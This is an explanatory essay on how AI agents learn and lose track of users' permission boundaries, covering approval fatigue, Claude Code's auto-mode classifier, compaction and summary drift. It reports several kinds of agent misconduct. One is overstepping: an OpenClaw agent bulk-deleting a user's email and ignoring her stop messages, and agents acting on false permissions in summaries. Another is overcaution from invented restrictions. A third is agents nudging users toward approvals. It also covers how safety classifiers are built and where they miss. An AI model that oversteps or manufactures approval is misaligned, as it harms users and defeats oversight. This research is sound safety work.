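Users of coding agents approve nearly all permission requests. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that people accepted 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, found a similar rate for Amazon's coding agent. In one week of sessions, Kiro's command-line version asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of those requests. Many users had turned approvals off altogether, and 13.4% of the Kiro sessions and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began that way.

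These rates can't show how carefully people decide. If users approve every acceptable action, then

refusal rate = (share of proposals that are unacceptable) × (share of those that users catch).

A refusal rate of 3% could mean that 3% of an agent's proposals are unacceptable and users catch all of them, or that 30% are unacceptable and users catch one in ten.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by planting an action they know to be unacceptable and seeing whether people stop it. They can also check whether people refuse less often as they see more prompts, or ask them to reconsider past approvals when they have more time.

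Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Even if they approved every harmless command, they were only 1.16 times (100%/86.4%) as likely to approve a harmless command as a dangerous one, so an approval was almost worthless as evidence that a command was harmless. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

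The testers probably had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. The decline over a session is also uncertain, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The figures therefore compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces prompts. Still, 13.6% is so low that real users would have to be several times as careful before their approvals were good evidence of what they wanted.

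Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. This rate isn't directly comparable to the one for single commands, because a plan gives people more to disagree with and rejecting one may be a way to ask for changes. Still, the difference suggests that the same people pay more attention to some questions than to others.

### What users say about their own approvals

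*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who built the permission assistant.) Of seven kinds of action, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one without close review. For each kind, only a minority said so, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

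People who are careful in other ways may still approve actions quickly. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other respondents, a difference that was not statistically significant. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make people review more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

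One possible explanation is that experienced users watch what the agent does and interrupt it when necessary, instead of studying each prompt. In the survey, 57% said they worked this way. An agent that learned from such a user's approvals and ignored the interruptions would miss the better evidence of what the user wants. Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so people may be less careful when approving the actions of agents they trust more.

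All of this is self-reported. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can also be sensible, and Wu, Wermke and colleagues therefore treat it as a habit, not a mistake. But even when such an approval does no harm at the time, the agent may learn from it and apply it to a case that deserved more thought.

Salerno and colleagues found the same mixture in their survey. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work and didn't read anything the agent produced.

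A user can read an approval prompt carefully and still not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run everything without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

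### Sincere approvals that rest on a mistake

Even when people understand a request for data, they may misjudge whether the agent needs it. In the study behind Wu and colleagues' permission assistant, a quarter of the permission questions included data the task didn't require. Although every question came with a warning that this might happen, only 3.0% of participants never shared unnecessary data.

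Participants also selected the data they thought the assistant would need, so the researchers could compare what people believed with what they shared:

| | Shared when participants thought it necessary | Shared when participants thought it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Data the task needed | 88.9% | 67.1% |
| Data the task didn't need | 78.2% | 37.6% |

When participants wrongly thought a task needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time. Many of these approvals were probably sincere, but they depended on a false belief. Suppose Ruth gives a travel service her passport number because she thinks a domestic flight requires it. Her agent might conclude that she is happy to share the number with travel services, when she was only willing to share whatever the booking required.

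The 37.6% is harder to interpret. These participants shared data they had judged unnecessary, perhaps because they weren't paying attention or because they didn't mind. For example, people shared the name of their online workspace unnecessarily 88.9% of the time, and few of them would be upset later. Sharing more than a task needs is not always an overstep.

Yan's simulated day provides better evidence that people can sincerely approve things they never asked for. It included seven actions that went beyond the user's requests. Of the 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were traveling. People clicking without looking would not have treated the two so differently.

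How an agent asks can also change the answer. Participants who were asked to approve each action said yes to 40.3% of the seven unrequested actions, while those who had first set their own rules said yes to 66.8% of the ones they saw. Part of the gap arises because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts. That can't explain all of it, since participants with rules also let through more of the seven actions overall. Among those asked to approve each action, the outcomes matched their earlier stated preferences about 75% of the time.

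### How a model can predict clicks and still overstep

Suppose Ruth's agent proposes 1,000 actions. If she thought about each one, she would accept 900 and refuse 100. In practice she is busy, so she approves all 900 of the acceptable ones but refuses only 30 of the others. Her approval rate is 97%, the same as in Claude Code and Kiro. Three models could then try to predict her answers:

| Model | Agreement with her clicks | Oversteps |
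|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 97% | 100 |
| Predicts every click correctly | 100% | 70 |
| Knows what she would accept on reflection | 93% | 0 |

The only model that never oversteps gets the lowest score. A developer who chose the model that best predicted her clicks would pick the second, which oversteps on 70% of the actions she would refuse on reflection. Collecting more clicks wouldn't help, because she would keep making the same kind of mistake. The accuracy figures for Wu and colleagues' permission assistant can't rule out this problem, for the same reason.

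A developer could detect it by testing the model on a small number of more careful answers. Ruth could review 50 randomly chosen approvals at a quiet moment, with each action's effects spelled out. In this example, 70 of her 970 approvals were mistakes, so a sample of 50 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one.

### Reviewing actions instead of copying clicks

Anthropic and Amazon have responded by having a model review actions in the user's place. The model checks each action against general criteria and any rules the user has set, rather than predicting what the user would click.

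Claude Code's version, auto mode, began as a research preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by 12 November it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Auto mode allows three kinds of action without review: those that only read or search, edits to files inside the project, and actions covered by the user's narrower "always allow" rules. It ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.

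Everything else goes to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Its instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion and sending internal data to outsiders. Users can change these, add exceptions, and list the services they trust. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

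Kiro's "Approve for me", which launched in November, gives more weight to the user's rules. It first applies any rule that allows an action, forbids it or requires asking the user. A model reviews only the actions that no rule covers, then approves them, blocks them or asks the user if it can't decide.

In the Anthropic tests described earlier, auto mode needlessly blocked only 0.4% of benign actions. The share of bad actions it misses has varied a great deal from test to test:

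| Test | Missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

Anthropic commissioned or ran the first four tests. On the third, auto mode did far better than the testers, though the blogger Simon Willison pointed out that it would still have let through about one dangerous command in nine. The last test comes from an independent paper, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, whose figure appears in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The miss rate was high partly because the agent could do damage by editing project files, which the classifier doesn't review.

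This pattern makes sense for a system that relies mainly on general criteria. Almost everybody would object to a command that wipes a production database, so a reviewer doesn't need to know much about the user to block it. But when a request is ambiguous, the right answer depends on what the particular user meant. A general reviewer wouldn't know that Ruth objects to deleting old client emails unless she had told it.

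Auto mode's classifier can still treat an earlier approval as covering more than the user intended. The 52 real actions in the test came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The test would leave out any overstep that an employee approved without looking and nobody noticed later, so the true miss rate could be higher than 17%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions manually may do riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

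Giri and Raina report that in a week of Kiro's use inside Amazon, rules settled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the rest. The model let roughly 97% of those go ahead, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. Kiro's users had approved almost exactly the same share of requests when they decided themselves. The two sets of actions were different, and Giri and Raina give no error rates, so the model may have approved some actions it shouldn't have. Still, it reviewed every action it received and approved nearly all of them, so the users' similar rate doesn't prove they were careless.

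### Getting more from the user's answers

Replacing the user's judgment with a general reviewer's loses much of what is personal about a boundary. Supporters of learning from users can reply that an agent should rely more on the user's most informative answers and ask questions in a way that produces better answers.

An experiment by Hossain and colleagues helps to test both ideas. Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had stated. One group saw a short description of each action, and a second saw its exact details. A third also saw the user's instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth saw everything the third did, plus a sentence explaining the overall effect. They could read, for example, that the agent had built an attachment from raw invoice rows when the user had allowed it to send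 only totals.

The last two columns below, calculated from the approval rates, show how much more likely legitimate requests were to be approved than unsafe ones, and how much more likely unsafe requests were to be refused than legitimate ones.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Weight of an approval | Weight of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
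| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Explanation of the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 3.6 | 5.4 |

Refusals were more informative than approvals under every prompt. If the agent initially estimates a 10% chance that an action is unacceptable, an approval with the short description lowers that estimate to about 6%, while a refusal raises it to about 38%. This supports learning mainly from refusals, and perhaps also from actions the user later undoes, since few people undo something by reflex. However, when users refuse only 3% of requests, an agent may wait a long time for enough refusals to learn from.

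Clearer prompts made approvals about twice as informative but took about twice as long to answer. Even if two approvals of the short description were independent, their combined weight would be only 2.8, compared with 3.6 for one approval of the explained version. Asking half as many questions and explaining each one properly could therefore teach an agent more for the same amount of the user's time.

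Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The study was small, so the further gain from explaining the effect could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, which probably kept participants alert. After 50 harmless prompts in a row, people might skip even a clear explanation.

There is reason to ask users for approval less often and at better moments. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones and another two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that 65% of their respondents wanted a check before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted the agent to pause when their instructions were ambiguous.

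An agent could also give approvals different weights. In Jeon and colleagues' model of choice, for example, it could lower β, which measures how reliable the user's choices are, when the user answers within a second or has already answered dozens of prompts. Ruth's agent would then infer little from her hurried approvals. It could still use them to archive newsletters, where a mistake is easy to reverse, but it would need a more careful answer before deleting a contract.

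## How learned and written boundaries drift

Drift is a growing mismatch between the boundary an agent works with and the one its user holds. It happens when the user's boundary changes, when permissions pile up because nothing removes them, or when software alters the agent's record of the boundary while storing or summarizing it. The last two can happen even if Ruth's own boundary stays the same.

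### When the user changes

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measured how often new experiences change what people want. Over 13 weeks, 160 people repeatedly described something new they planned to do and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated the same preferences again. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points. Some of these shifts may be noise, since people don't always rate the same thing the same way. But the results suggest that preferences often change in jumps, several at a time, and that most new experiences change them little.

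An agent that weighs all its evidence equally is slow to notice a jump. Suppose Ruth approves 40 deletions of one kind and then refuses the next five. A simple estimate of her chance of approving another adds one approval and one refusal to the record, so that a short record never produces 0% or 100%:

(40 + 1) / (40 + 5 + 2) = 87%.

The agent could instead discount old evidence, for example by multiplying the weight of every earlier decision by 0.9 each time a new one arrives. The five refusals then have a total weight of 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁴ = 4.10, and the 40 approvals have a total weight of 0.9⁵ + … + 0.9⁴⁴ = 5.82. The estimate becomes

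(5.82 + 1) / (5.82 + 4.10 + 2) = 57%.

A gentler discount responds more slowly but forgets less:

| Discount per decision | Estimate after 40 approvals and 5 refusals | Highest estimate that approvals alone can produce | Weight left on a refusal from 30 decisions ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | Close to 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 85% | 99% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 72% | 95% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 92% | 4% |

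With a discount of 0.9, the weights of all past decisions sum to at most 10, so even an endless run of approvals can't raise the estimated chance of approval above 92%. If an overstep is 20 times as bad as a needless block, the agent should act without asking only when that estimate is above 95%, so it would always ask.

Discounting also weakens rare prohibitions. Suppose Ruth once refused to let the agent delete a client's email, and the agent stopped proposing such deletions. She wanted that, but it also gives her no occasion to refuse again. If the agent keeps a separate estimate of the chance that she would approve deleting a client email, but discounts the evidence for it after every decision, 30 decisions about newsletters will raise that estimate from 33% to 49%. This is almost the 50% it would have with no evidence, although Ruth hasn't changed her mind. The agent could avoid this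 by discounting its evidence about client emails only when she decides about another client email.

Another remedy is to discount approvals but never refusals. This works badly for actions that Ruth usually accepts. If she approves 19 out of 20, then after 400 decisions her 20 refusals will still count in full, while her 380 approvals will count as fewer than 10. The agent will estimate a 33% chance of approval when the true figure is 95%. It would be better to store a serious refusal as a prohibition, separate from the running estimate, that stands until she withdraws it. Anthropic added similar "hard deny" rules to auto mode. The classifier is designed never to approve an action these rules cover, so a user who wants that action must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

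A permanent prohibition can also become outdated, and the agent won't find out if it never proposes the action. Approvals and prohibitions both need occasional checks, and the harm a mistake would do can help set an expiry date. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that Ruth stops accepting some kind of deletion, and that interrupting her does 1 unit of harm. If a wrong deletion does 20 units, asking becomes better than acting once there is a 5% chance that she has changed her mind, which takes about five months. If it does 200 units, the approval should expire after about two weeks, and if it does 2, after almost six years. These figures count only the next deletion, but one answer can cover many later ones, so the agent should ask somewhat sooner.

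An agent does not have to wait for an expiry date if it sees signs of a change. If Ruth were still refusing only one deletion in ten, the chance of her refusing the next five in a row would be one in 100,000. After such a run, the agent should ask her what has changed, because it would learn more from her answer than from any discount.

A rising approval rate is harder to interpret because it can reflect either looser boundaries or fatigue. Users of the location-sharing app Locaccino relaxed their rules as they gained experience, but people also approve prompts less carefully over time. Discounting older decisions gives the most weight to the latest approvals, even when they reflect only fatigue.

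Agents could also watch for events in the user's life, but language models are poor at working out what such events imply. In Li and colleagues' test, simulated users talked with an assistant for six months and sometimes mentioned an event, such as becoming a chief executive, without saying how their preferences had changed. Models then picked one of five replies. When a preference had changed, one of the four wrong replies suited the old preference. If models had spread their errors evenly, that reply would have made up 25% of them. It made up 29.2% on average, and more than 25% for each of the 25 models.

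The excess is small, and the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. But two newer models also struggled when given just the relevant conversations for 200 questions about changed preferences. GPT-6 Astra got 27.0% right and Gemini 4 Argon got 58.0%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively. When Ruth mentions a new job, her agent should therefore ask whether it affects how she wants her mail handled instead of trying to infer the answer.

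### Permissions that nobody removes

Suppose Ruth is preparing her tax return in April, and her agent asks to forward a receipt to her accountant. She clicks "always allow" to get the job done. In October the return is long finished, but the agent can still forward her receipts without asking, even though she might now refuse.

Clicking "always allow" saves a rule, and the agent may do anything that at least one saved rule covers. Further clicks can expand these permissions but never reduce them. Wang, Li and Tian call the result "scope creep". Small errors also add up. If Ruth saves 40 rules and each independently has a 3% chance of covering something she would refuse, the chance that at least one does is 70%.

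The saved rule may also be much broader than the action the user saw. Someone who approves one Python program might save a rule that allows every Python program, and a Python program can do almost anything, including deleting files. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules, like the Python one, that allowed nearly as much. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

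How fast access widens depends on how broadly the software saves approvals. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of actions that would once have needed approval but ran without it after 64 ordinary tasks. The share was 11% and 12% in two coding agents that saved approvals narrowly, and 84% and 100% in two that saved them broadly.

Some growth in saved permissions is desirable, because the point of saving a rule is to avoid answering the same question again. But 22.4% of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. Asking each time prevents permissions from accumulating but brings back all the interruptions.

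Auto mode suspends the broadest saved rules but doesn't delete them. They apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so a user who leaves auto mode for one task gets all those permissions back. An expiry date would remove the permission. For Ruth's receipts, the natural date is the day her tax return is finished.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which instructions and facts each permission depends on and gives each instruction and fact a version number. When the user changes an instruction, the permissions that relied on the old version lapse and the rest stay in force. In the paper's example, a user has approved flights for two passengers and then changes the second passenger's date. The approval for the second passenger's flight lapses, but the first passenger's booking is unaffected. If the new flight costs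 120 dollars and the user had set a limit of 100, the agent asks only about raising the limit for the second passenger.

In simulated airline and retail tasks with three language models, this made agents' actions safer than existing safeguards did. But a developer had to write down in advance what each kind of permission depends on. Ruth's agent would stop forwarding receipts only if someone had recorded that the permission was for her tax return.

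### An instruction that dropped out of the conversation

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, many agents use compaction, in which a model summarizes the earlier conversation and the agent continues from the summary without most of the original text. If the summary leaves out a restriction, the agent may act as though the user had never stated it.

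This appears to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, when she was using OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email. (Yan's example of an agent that ignored an instruction to confirm before acting is the same incident.) In a post that Willison reproduced, Yue said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails in bulk. She sent it several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer hosting it.

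Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that the instruction had worked well when Yue first tested the agent on a small "toy" inbox. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". A trial on a small inbox can't reveal this problem because the conversation never gets long enough for compaction.

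Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive. She said she might have missed one and hadn't yet worked that part out.

Afterwards, the agent added Yue's instruction to a memory file. Its contents survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Claude Code likewise loads the user's instruction file at the start of every session, along with notes the agent has written from the user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic warns that neither is enforced, so these files preserve a restriction but don't guarantee that the agent obeys it. If Yue had not given the agent the technical ability to delete mail, her messages would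 have been safe whatever the summary left out.

A model can also come to follow an instruction less closely while the instruction is still in the conversation. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that even capable models follow a user's preferences less well as conversations get longer and as users express those preferences less explicitly.

### Permissions that a summary invents

A summary can also add permissions or restrictions that the user never stated. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested how often this happens and whether it changes what agents do. Small open-weight models worked on invented tasks, such as merging customer records and publishing reports. Each task had a separate ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. Partway through, the agent wrote a summary, and a fresh copy of the model continued from that summary alone.

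Two AI readers checked summaries that an automatic filter had flagged. On new test tasks, they confirmed false permissions in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's, and false restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the filter could have missed some. Even low rates matter for an agent that runs for months. If each summary independently had a 1.3% chance of introducing a false permission, the chance of at least one in 50 summaries would be 48%.

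Many of the false permissions came from real approvals or remarks. In one task, a man approved renaming a folder and later withdrew his approval. The summary mentioned the approval but not the withdrawal, and the next copy of the agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. In other tasks, the summary recorded a remark as permission even though the speaker had no authority to approve anything.

To find out whether the false sentences caused unauthorized actions, Chu took 30 summaries that contained them and ran the next stage four times from each, changing only what the agent could read:

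| What the agent could read | Runs with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|
| The original summary | 24 of 120 |
| The summary with neutral text in place of the false permissions | 7 of 120 |
| The summary with neutral text in place of other sentences | 25 of 120 |
| The full history | 0 of 120 |

This is good evidence that false permissions can cause oversteps, at least in these models. However, Chu decided to pool the two sets of runs behind the table only after seeing results, and all the improvement came from one model on four kinds of task. In a later set, replacing the false permissions had a smaller effect, reducing runs with unauthorized actions from 17 to 11 of 48, and 4 runs still had them when agents were given the full history. The agents also never saw the user's original request after compaction, which probably made the summary more influential than it would be in a commercial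 product. Larger models may be harder to mislead. False permissions led to no unauthorized actions in a small check of two larger models, though nearly all the cases came from one task that had rarely produced oversteps before.

Removing a false permission works much better than adding a correction. When Chu planted a false permission in summaries, agents took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Appending a correct statement of what was allowed reduced this only to 42, while replacing the false permission with neutral text reduced it to 1. If Ruth withdraws an approval, her agent should remove the old approval from its notes instead of just writing the withdrawal underneath.

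False restrictions, which lead to needless questions, were harder to fix. In the main planned test of 148 runs, agents asked for confirmation in 126. Replacing the false restriction with neutral text lowered this only to 119, while stating what was really allowed lowered it to 43. Often an agent had asked to publish to the wrong place, been refused, and written in its summary that publishing needed approval. Removing that sentence didn't tell the next copy of the agent where it could publish.

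The vague sentence "Some actions need approval" in the agents' original instructions also encouraged false restrictions. Chu replaced it with a sentence requiring approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request. On new tasks, the share of summaries with false restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. A user who writes "be careful with my files" may get similar needless caution. But the more exact wording is safe only if the user has listed everything that needs approval, and people often leave things out.

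The simplest protection is to keep the user's own words. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that a model-written summary can end up where software would normally read the user's request. They recommend that whatever decides on permissions read the user's messages unchanged, while the agent works from the summary. Asking a model to take better notes may not be enough. When Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to write notes on changed preferences and answer from those notes, the models scored 21.5% and 42.0%, lower than when they read the conversations themselves.

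### Whether an agent can shift what it learns

An agent might also move the user's boundary towards its own estimate. If Ruth's agent keeps offering to answer clients for her, she may get used to the idea and start saying yes. The agent would then have predicted her approval correctly, but partly because it kept asking.

Some evidence suggests that using AI changes what people want from it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for five minutes. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, even if they had wanted a person. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences towards AI and away from people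 for personal matters.

In the same study, preferences shifted when conversations turned personal but showed virtually no change when they covered other subjects, which is a reason to expect less influence from an agent that sorts mail. The GATE experiment also found no sign that a model's questions shifted participants' preferences, though participants answered questions for only five minutes. Neither study measured what people let an agent do.

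An agent that has learned a user's views may influence that user more than a stranger would. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) reports that, in an experiment with 1,000 people, participants considered assistants that shared their opinions more trustworthy and persuasive. Matching the user's personality had little or no such effect. Users who find an assistant persuasive would change their minds more easily, though they won't necessarily do so.

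Ruth's approval rate rises whether the agent has learned her boundary or widened it, so a developer can't tell from the approval log which has happened. This matters most if the developer trains the agent to win approvals, because both earn the same reward. A company could test for influence by stopping the agents of some randomly chosen users from proposing a certain kind of action for a few months, then asking all users whether they would accept such actions. If users who had received the proposals were more willing, the proposals had probably changed their minds. That wouldn't always be bad, because some users may relax after seeing the agent do the work well.

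### Drift in examples, answers and written rules

Past examples, answers to queries and written rules go out of date in different ways:

| Evidence | When the user changes | When permissions accumulate | When a model summarizes the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past examples | Old decisions outweigh new ones for a time | Little effect unless the agent saves them as rules | The summary may omit a rare refusal |
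| Answers to queries | Wrong until the agent asks again | "Always allow" answers pile up | The summary may omit a condition or a withdrawal |
| Written rules | Wrong until the user edits them | Exceptions pile up if the user only adds permissions | Rules that exist only in the conversation may vanish |

Of these, only examples can follow a change without extra effort from Ruth, because she keeps making decisions anyway. For the same reason, they can also shift when they shouldn't, as she tires of prompts or gets used to the agent's proposals. The agent didn't influence how she sorted her mail before she had it, but those decisions are also the oldest evidence.

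A written rule stays the same until someone edits it, so hundreds of routine approvals can't override a rare prohibition. But the rule becomes outdated if Ruth changes her mind and doesn't edit it, and Locaccino's users seldom edited their rules.

A written rule can help detect drift in the examples. Suppose Ruth's rule forbids deleting client emails, but she has deleted three from a former client this month. An agent that learned only from her recent behavior might start deleting client emails, and one that followed only the rule would not detect the conflict. An agent with a dated log of her decisions and an unaltered copy of the rule could show her both and ask whether former clients still count as clients.

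## How inferred boundaries fail in new situations

An agent can misjudge Ruth's boundary even when its evidence is recent and accurate, because a handful of decisions rarely fits only one boundary. In her first four decisions, she let the agent archive a newsletter, archive a receipt and delete a newsletter, but not delete an email from a client. At least three boundaries fit all four decisions, and they disagree about what the agent may do next:

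| Possible boundary | Delete a receipt? | Archive a client's email? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only newsletters | No | Yes |
| Leave client email alone | Yes | No |
| Do nothing irreversible to mail from people | Yes | Yes |

If the boundary is "delete only newsletters", the agent may archive any email. If Ruth is concerned about irreversible actions on mail from people, the agent may delete a receipt, because a shop's computer sent it, and archive the client's email, because she can move it back. Another thousand approvals for deleting newsletters wouldn't help the agent tell which of the three boundaries is right, because all three allow those deletions.

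### Acting without a matching example

The agent could allow only exact repeats of actions Ruth has approved, which would block both new actions whichever boundary she has. But no two messages are identical, so the agent still has to decide what counts as a repeat. If she approved deleting a shop's newsletter, deleting one from her child's school counts as a repeat only if the agent records both simply as newsletters.

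The agent could instead rely on general norms. A language model would probably guess that people want to keep receipts and don't mind an agent archiving mail. It would then archive the client's email, overstepping if Ruth wants client email left alone.

*PrivacySIM* (2026), which tests how well language models simulate people's privacy choices, notes that few of the requests in Wu and colleagues' permission study got the same answer from everyone. But for rare and serious actions, the agent may have little to go on except norms, because a user who has never taken such an action may not object to it.

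The agent could instead escalate both new actions to Ruth. Her answers would show which of the three boundaries is hers or, if she refused both, that none of them is. ARIEL, which answers only when an earlier decision entails the new one, would escalate both.

### The smallest set that covers the approvals

Between exact repeats and guesswork, an agent can generalize as little as its assumptions allow. It starts with a class H of boundaries that it considers possible. Given a set S of approved actions, it keeps every boundary in H that includes all of them, and allows only what all the remaining boundaries allow:

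closure(S) = the intersection of every h in H with S ⊆ h.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is safe for an agent to intersect all the boundaries in the class H that fit the user's approvals. If the user's true boundary belongs to H and everything the user approved is in fact acceptable, the true boundary is one of those the agent intersects, so the result can't contain anything outside it. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (2025) proves that a learner that updates after each mistake likewise errs only by rejecting something acceptable. An agent that never spends more than the highest price Ruth has approved uses this intersection method, with price limits as the class.

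Suppose H contains only the three boundaries in the table. All three allow deleting newsletters and archiving anything except client email, so the agent may do both. If one of the three is right, the agent could archive a note from a colleague without overstepping, even though it has never proposed doing so before. It would block both disputed actions.

The resulting rule is not one of the original three, which is a problem if the system has to show Ruth a single rule from a fixed list. Whichever one it picks will allow something that another forbids. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a learner restricted in this way also needs a short list of rules, all consistent with the approvals, in which only a small share allow any given action outside the smallest set. The learner can then pick a rule from the list at random. Ruth's three boundaries can't form such a list, because any random choice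 among them allows at least one of the disputed actions half the time or more. A longer rule, "delete only newsletters and archive anything except client email", avoids the problem.

The guarantee fails if the agent assumes the wrong class. Suppose it assumes that every boundary consists of a list of allowed actions and a list of allowed mail types, and that the user accepts every combination of the two. This is a natural assumption, and *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) includes similar classes among those the method can learn efficiently. Ruth's approvals involve two actions and two types of mail, so the smallest set that covers them is

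{archive, delete} × {newsletter, receipt}.

This contains four combinations, including deleting a receipt. She never approved that, and it is an overstep if she wants the agent to delete only newsletters. The proof still holds in that case, but her boundary isn't in the assumed class, because no pair of lists can allow archiving receipts and deleting newsletters without also allowing the agent to delete receipts.

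Her refusal to let the agent delete a client's email doesn't reveal the problem either, because that action already lies outside the set and the log still looks consistent with the agent's assumption. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) points out that refusals have no influence on the set this method produces. An agent should still check whether any refusal falls inside the set, because that would prove that the class is wrong or an approval was a mistake.

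A larger class H of candidate boundaries is more likely to contain the true one, but it leaves the agent less able to generalize. If H contains every possible set of actions, the agent can allow only exact repeats of actions the user has already approved. The designer therefore has to decide, before knowing much about the user, how far the agent may generalize.

Mistaken approvals are the other weakness. In the earlier example where Ruth was busy, 70 of her 970 approvals were mistakes. At that rate, 20 approvals have a 78% chance of including at least one mistake. If she mistakenly approved deleting a client's email, the set of combinations would grow to include all client email, and nothing in the method would shrink it again.

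### Confidence outside familiar cases

Most agents built on language models estimate probabilities instead of calculating sets. Suppose Ruth has approved all 200 deletions of automated mail that her agent has proposed. Adding one approval and one refusal to the record, as before, gives a 201/202, or 99.5%, chance that she will approve the next one. That is reasonable for the mail she usually gets. Then a court's automated system emails her a hearing date. If the agent records this only as automated mail, it will estimate a 99.5% chance that she would approve deleting the notice, although none of the 200 approvals involved anything like it.

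Tests in other fields show the same problem. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) examined classifiers that refuse to answer when their confidence is low. As the inputs became less like the training data, refusals no longer separated hard cases from easy ones, and the classifiers gave wrong answers with high confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar problem in models that interpret satellite images. Setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit fell to zero as the images became more distorted. For the most overconfident models, setting those predictions aside reduced accuracy.

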